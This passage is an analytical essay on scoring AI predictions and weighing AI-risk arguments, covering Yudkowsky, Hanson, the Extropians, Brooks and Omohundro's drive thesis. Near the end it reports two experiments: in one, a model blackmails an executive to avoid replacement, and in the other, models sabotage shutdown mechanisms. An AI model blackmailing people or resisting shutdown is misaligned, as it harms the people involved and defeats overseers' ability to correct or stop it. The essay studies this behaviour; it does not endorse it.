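Organisers could reduce this problem by drawing tests at random from all the benchmarks published in a given year, including those on which models made no progress. They would also have to watch for changes to the tests. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, after people had made their forecasts. The AI Digest could not grade its question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its list of risks.

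More questions don't help much if one development settles several of them. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because they reflect a single underlying ability. If the forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.5, five questions would provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. A grader should report results for the whole list and separately for groups of questions that probably share a cause.

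Some participants also leave before the end. Of the AI Digest's 421 forecasters, 380 answered the first question and 317 answered the question about revenue. If all 104 missing people had expected more revenue than everyone who answered, the full group's median would be at about the 67th percentile of the answers received. If they had all expected less, it would be at about the 34th. Only 111 people gave a usable range for revenue, so the finding that 58% of these ranges contained the true figure covers about a quarter of the participants.

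## How much credit arguments about AI risk have earned

Most questions in surveys and tournaments are about test scores, revenue and dates. But many people look at the record of AI predictions to learn how seriously to take the warning that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from humanity. People who believe the warning often add that those who make it have been right about AI before.

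"Right about AI" can mean at least four things, and a grader should keep them on separate lists.

| Claim | What it says | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | AI will change society enormously | Largely right |
| Timing | A given kind of AI will exist by a given year | Many early dates failed; many recent forecasts were too slow |
| Behaviour | Advanced systems will do certain unwanted things, such as resisting shutdown | Some of it has appeared in experiments |
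| Catastrophe | Such systems will kill or disempower humanity | Has not happened; many forecasts are not due |

Being right about one claim earns credit for another only to the extent that the same reasoning supports both. Someone who correctly predicted rapid AI progress by extrapolating computing power deserves to be taken seriously about how quickly AI will improve next. But we can't infer from that extrapolation whether the improved systems will resist shutdown.

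An invented example shows how much credit the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe can earn from a correct prediction that AI would become important. Suppose that in 2015 someone assigned a probability to each of three views of AI. The third column shows how likely AI was, under each view, to become as important as it is now.

| View in 2015 | Probability | Chance of AI becoming this important | Probability afterwards |
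|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fizzle out | 60% | 10% | 14% |
| AI will be very important and go well | 30% | 90% | 64% |
| AI will be very important and end in catastrophe | 10% | 90% | 21% |

AI's rise was nine times as probable on either of the last two views as on the first. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. The probability of catastrophe has doubled, so people who feared AI do earn some credit for predicting that it would be important. But the optimistic view has gained in the same proportion, and the odds between the two are still 3 to 1. Ray Kurzweil also expected AI to transform the world, but he imagined people merging happily with machines. To choose between him and the people who fear AI, we need an observation that is more probable on one view than on the other.

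### Matthews's change of mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. He recalls knowing the movement mainly for its work on global poverty and animal welfare, and being surprised that so many people there were talking about AI. In an article for Vox, he worried that speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from people and animals it could help. Eleven years later, he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong.

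Matthews attributes the mistake partly to his assumption that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or less interested in it. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. In the summer of 2015, OpenAI did not exist and neither did the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the case for powerful AI had to depend on extrapolation and abstract reasoning. He still considers that kind of reasoning risky, but says it worked "shockingly well in this case".

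As evidence, Matthews names three people he met at the conference. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, Amanda Askell shaped the personality of its Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because Matthews says he does not remember everyone he talked to, and people who later became famous are easier to remember. The conference's attendance list would be a better source of examples, since it would include people who chose to work on something else, or who chose AI and had little success. Two of the three people he names were not yet working full-time on AI safety in 2015. All three careers are also mainly evidence about whether AI would be important, because these people would be influential today whether or not AI is dangerous.

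The forecasts Matthews cites are better evidence. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came out of this community, made predictions in late 2024 about AI in 2025. Matthews calls them very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated what AI companies would earn. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion, which would make the projection 20% to 26% too low. Most other people would have been much less accurate. But these forecasts were about money and the pace of progress only a year or two ahead.

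Cotra's longer-range work had mixed results. Her 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive included estimates of how fast the main inputs to AI progress would grow. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the model was close on spending and the price of computing, but it had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency multiplies by 3.7 at 30% a year and by 243 at 200% a year, so the model would have underestimated this input by a factor of about 65. The error made AI seem further away than it was, so it doesn't support the view that the community exaggerates, but it is a reason not to judge long-range models by year-ahead forecasts.

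Matthews used to dismiss predictions of 30% annual economic growth outright. He now listens to them but remains extremely sceptical, a modest change that the record justifies. He also says he trusts "this specific community" much more than before, which is harder to justify because, as he points out, its members disagree widely about the danger. He can't use trust in the group as a whole to decide whether to believe those who put the risk at 5% or those who put it at 99%.

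### The Extropians' other predictions

Matthews mentions the Extropians as one case in which speculation of this kind went badly wrong. They were an online group of libertarian technology enthusiasts in the 1990s. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (Tabarrok, 2023) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler and Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. While reading the group's archived forum, Tabarrok was constantly surprised by how much of the modern discussion of AI and threats to human existence had already taken place by 1996.

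The second piece looks back at predictions from 1995 by Drexler, the cryptographer Nick Szabo and five others. They estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and "reproducing asteroid eaters", machines that mine asteroids and copy themselves. Neither exists in 2026, so any date they gave that has passed was wrong.

These failures matter for the AI warnings to the extent that both came from the same reasoning. The Extropians often started from what physics allows and concluded that engineers would achieve it fairly soon. Anyone who credits this reasoning with foreseeing AI should also count the failed prediction of asteroid eaters against it. The failures don't count against someone who reached a conclusion about AI in another way, for instance by studying how neural networks learn.

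Quoting only the topic a group got right also exaggerates its foresight. Suppose a group makes ten independent bold claims, each with a 20% chance of coming true by luck. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so at least one comes true 89% of the time. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* similarly argues that pulp science fiction was so varied that someone could find a plausible match in it for almost any later invention.

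We can compare this lucky group with an insightful one whose claims each have a 40% chance.

| What a grader learns | Lucky group | Insightful group | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the ten claims came true | 89% | 99% | 1.1 |
| A claim the grader had picked in advance came true | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Exactly two of the ten came true | 30% | 12% | 0.4 |
| Exactly five of the ten came true | 3% | 20% | 7.6 |

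A single hit has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 if the group's admirers looked for it after the fact, though they may quote it as if the ratio were 2. If just two of the ten claims came true, the full record counts against the group. Real claims are rarely equally difficult, and one about AI may matter more than nine others together. That importance is a good reason to study the claim closely, but it doesn't make a lucky guess less likely.

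A researcher could sample the Extropians' record properly. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages. If one message in fifty contains a gradable prediction, a random draw of 5,000 messages would yield about 100 predictions, chosen without regard to who became famous or which technologies succeeded.

### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky helped found the institute that later became MIRI. He and Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the argument that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could kill everyone. By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argues that people should not defer to him more than to any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

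In Garfinkel's oldest example, from 1999, Yudkowsky, then about twenty, guessed that powerful nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He thought that someone would almost certainly misuse it and destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. The date was wrong, but the extinction forecast depended on the nanotechnology arriving, so a grader should mark that part void under the rule for unmet conditions. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrongly expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

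The next example is harder to grade. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having some deep insights and building an AI that could reprogram itself and rapidly become far more powerful. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content mattered more. Garfinkel thinks the following decade favoured Hanson's side, because progress came from huge amounts of computing and data. Garfinkel also presents Yudkowsky as accepting that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but his own footnote says Yudkowsky had replied that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the very end of a process that would first take some number of years.

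People who know the subject well disagree about whose predictions did better. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a great record without making forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would matter, and had done unusually well to expect general methods to beat ones engineered for each domain. But Christiano thought the idea of nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions.

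Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that OpenAI had only about thirty people when it released GPT-2 in 2019, and perhaps sixty for GPT-3. Ten months later another commenter, Zack Davis, counted 290 names on the contributor list for GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view and said he had been moving away from it. The exchange was a small but useful piece of grading because it checked his view against a number that either of them could have predicted in advance.

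*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that each year the computing power used for training grew about 3.6 times and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, computing supplied 54% of the combined growth and better algorithms 46%. For the debate, these figures suggest that Yudkowsky was wrong that a basement's worth of computing would be enough to reach the frontier, but that ideas contributed almost as much as hardware. Whether AI will rapidly improve itself remains open, and a member of the old Extropian list says some AI now at least technically qualifies as self-improving.

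Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked". He defends the choice by saying that many readers already admire Yudkowsky, who often draws attention to his successes. The list shows that Yudkowsky's record is not uniformly excellent, but like any collection of misses, it can't be used to calculate a hit rate. If Yudkowsky's general remarks about the importance of AI are too vague to count as hits, general remarks that now look wrong should be excluded for the same reason, which leaves only the dated statements from 1999 and 2001. In reflections he added to the discussion, Garfinkel said that in a second version he would either drop the overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

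Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. People with cleaner records mostly made no big claims. This is a problem with hit rates, which don't penalize silence. Ngo also points out that effective altruists have moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Many of them moved because they had read Yudkowsky, so their agreement isn't independent support for his views.

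Ngo would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and still give his worldview a lot of weight. Garfinkel answers that an original thinker can be a poor source of probabilities. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, showed why the probabilities matter. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a deadly pandemic saves humanity in only one case in 10,000, so work on pandemics loses nearly all its value as protection against extinction. If the chance is below 50%, that work keeps more than half its value. A reader can therefore credit Yudkowsky with the idea that AI might be dangerous without accepting his estimate of how dangerous it is.

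### Which arguments reach us

People who judge the arguments themselves instead of track records face another selection problem. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that the case for AI risk has been filtered, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paid people to develop and publicise arguments for it, while nobody paid for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to look for their flaws. If a hundred people look for reasons to worry and five look for reasons not to, we should expect to hear more good arguments for worrying, even if the danger is small. Sempere concluded that such arguments should not lead people to put the probability of catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% or 80%.

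Rob Bensinger, who handled research communications at MIRI, disagreed. MIRI originally wanted to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and it became worried only after examining its assumptions. Its first big donor, Peter Thiel, stopped giving within a few years because he found it too gloomy. Bensinger also pointed out that machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who work on AI risk and have good reason to argue that their work is safe. We would also see many arguments for risk if the danger were real and people had noticed it.

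The story about Thiel is decent evidence that MIRI did not adopt its views for money. But people who work on AI risk are self-selected, as AGI researchers are, because someone who finds the arguments unconvincing will seldom spend a career on them. Garfinkel suggests averaging the views of thoughtful people who have studied the risk, but he allows that selection may have biased that group towards overestimating it.

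Bensinger is right that readers can guard against selection, since they can look for counterarguments and check each step. Selection matters most for people who cannot check the steps and who judge by how many clever arguments they have heard.

### Sceptics who said AI would not

Sceptics also make claims that a grader can count. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected AI systems to be able to use CYC, a huge hand-built database of everyday facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Davis thinks language models, which learn from ordinary writing, have clearly refuted this. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, a claim that is at best a very poor description of what has happened since.

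Hanson had also asked experts how far their own fields had come towards human-level performance in the previous twenty years, and used the answers to support a forecast that human-level AI was centuries away. Melanie Mitchell had put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, which at a steady pace would leave about 380 more years. Her kind of puzzle involves spotting patterns in strings of letters. In 2022, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of these puzzles from an online list, and it got nine right. Ten puzzles don't cover everything Mitchell meant by analogy, but the result is hard to reconcile with a solution being centuries away.

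The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a much better record. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has updated them every year without changing the original entries. *Predictions Scorecard* gives dates for some entries and marks others "not in my lifetime", which Brooks defines as not before the end of 2049, so anyone can tell when he is wrong. The "not in my lifetime" entries can be proved wrong before that date but not right, so the first scorecards can only make them look worse.

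*Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) marks an entry green if Brooks got it exactly right, red if he was too pessimistic, and blue if he was too optimistic. The first entry of the form "by 2018" to turn blue did so that year. He also considered using a lighter blue where he had said "no earlier than" some year and the event still hadn't happened long afterwards. Such an entry is strictly correct however late the event is, but the extra colour is sensible because readers will take "no earlier than 2021" as a hint that something might happen around 2021.

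A sceptic's record divides into the same four claims. Hubert Dreyfus was right about the methods of the 1960s and wrong about digital computers, and the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to progress in mathematics that then happened. Such misses weaken a sceptic's confidence that AI is safe only if that confidence rested on the failed predictions. Someone who thought AI harmless because it would never understand language no longer has that reason for confidence, but the misses don't affect the case of someone who expected powerful AI and thought engineers could control it.

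### Omohundro's drives

Claims about behaviour are the most useful place to look for evidence, because they are closer to the disputed danger than claims about importance, and they can come true while people are still alive to check them. In one of the best known, Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would develop "drives" that nobody had programmed into them, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

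His examples include a superintelligent chess computer whose only goal is to play well. Armstrong and colleagues set out how it would reason. A better program plays better chess, so the computer improves itself. It restates its goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. It protects this function from changes that would make the computer care less about chess. It also protects itself, because it can't play if it no longer exists, and acquires more resources and power, because they help with almost any goal.

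In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues divided Omohundro's thesis about AI drives into a weak claim and a strong one. They considered the weak claim, that an AI of ordinary design could end up with these drives, "nearly certainly true", since every step makes the AI better at reaching its goal. The strong claim, that such an AI would very likely have them, needed extra assumptions that Omohundro had not established.

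Their main counterexample was people, many of whom avoid improving their reasoning or turn down powerful careers. If an AI could have any motivation that a human can have, some AIs might be equally unambitious. To keep the strong claim, Omohundro would have to say that superintelligent AIs will differ from those humans, or that the same humans would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Either might be true, but he offered no real evidence.

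Armstrong and colleagues also questioned the step from having a goal to maximising a utility function. Omohundro relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that an agent can be exploited if its choices do not fit any such function. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with. But people with inconsistent preferences rarely lose much this way in practice. An AI might also have good reason to avoid reducing everything it values to one formula, because doing so could permanently lose something. The pressure to become a strict maximiser is strongest where rivals are ready to exploit every inconsistency.

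Garfinkel criticises the same step in later arguments by Yudkowsky. He cites objections by Shah and others, and says the theorem has little or no bearing on how future AI systems will behave. If Garfinkel is right, evidence that AI systems resist shutdown would support Omohundro's conclusion but not this part of his argument for it.

Armstrong and colleagues are too generous to the warnings on one point. They give the warnings credit because critics kept proposing easy solutions and the people who had issued the warnings found a flaw in each one. But those people were judging replies to their own arguments. The judgment of a panel with no stake in the outcome would have been more convincing.

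Two experiments from 2025 bear on the prediction about self-protection. In *Agentic Misalignment*, researchers at Anthropic put 16 models from several companies to work in simulated businesses. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, researchers at Palisade Research gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer might shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when told not to interfere with it, and the highest rate of sabotage was 97%.

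The second experiment fits Omohundro's reasoning closely, because the models had a task and shutdown would have prevented them from finishing it. But training may instead have taught the models to get past whatever blocks a task, or to act like the AIs in stories, without giving them any general tendency to protect themselves. The researchers also set up these situations to find out whether such behaviour could occur, so the rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use.

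Suppose that the strong claim starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. Suppose also that results like Palisade's had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 40% chance if the rival explanation is. The likelihood ratio is 2, and

new odds = 1/4 × 80/40 = 1/2

which is a probability of 33%. These inputs are guesses. Someone who thinks the rival explanation made the results 70% likely would get a ratio of 1.14 and a probability of only 22%.

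The blackmail experiment should raise the odds by much less than the first study, which doubled them, because both tested similar models, trained in similar ways, in situations designed to provoke them. Once one study has found self-protective behaviour, the other will probably find it too, whichever explanation is right. If the chance of that is now 95% under one explanation and 85% under the other, the likelihood ratio is 1.12, and the probability of the first explanation rises from 33% to 36%. Doubling the odds again, as if the studies were independent, would have raised it to 50%.

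Even this credit only partly extends to catastrophe, because an AI could resist shutdown and still be too weak to do much harm, or its operators could notice in time. If catastrophe has a 20% chance when the strong claim is true and a 2% chance when it is false, doubling the odds of the claim (from a probability of 20% to 33%) raises the overall probability of catastrophe from 5.6% to 8%, a noticeable but proportionally much smaller increase.

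### Why nobody finds a correct extinction forecast

No archive will contain a forecast of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to grade it. In the formula for selective memory, a is zero for such forecasts. Critics in any world where humans survive could therefore observe that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed.

Suppose a forecaster on each of 200 planets predicts extinction by 2010. The true chance of extinction is 90% on half of the planets, where the danger is serious, and 1% on the other half. About 91 of the 200 forecasts come true, a hit rate of 46%. But on the 109 planets still inhabited in 2011, every forecast was wrong, so survivors see a hit rate of zero.

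The survivors can still learn something from being alive. About 99 of the 109 live on the safer kind of planet, so each should now put the odds that the danger was small at about ten to one. (Some philosophers reject this inference because nobody could have observed the other outcome.) Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 was wrong, and the missing records of dead planets don't excuse it. Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors don't raise this problem and can be graded like any others.

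If a forecast is not yet due, the fact that the event hasn't happened can be only weak evidence against it. Suppose someone gives AI a 30% chance of causing extinction by 2050, but only a 3% chance by the end of 2026. A sceptic gives practically no chance of either. If humanity reaches 2027, the worried forecaster will have given that outcome a 97% chance and the sceptic almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, which lowers a 20% probability that the worried forecaster is right to 19.5%. If the forecast had been a 90% chance of extinction by a date that has now passed, the ratio would be about 0.1 and the probability would fall from 20% to 2.4%.

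Forecasters can be graded before 2050 if they say what they expect to see first, such as how AI systems will behave under particular tests or how quickly those systems will take over AI research. Christiano asked both sides for such predictions under Jotto999's post, after a long exchange about what each debater's views had implied. A forecaster who expects life to go on normally until a sudden catastrophe will make the same predictions as a sceptic for the years before it, so being right about those years will earn neither of them any credit.
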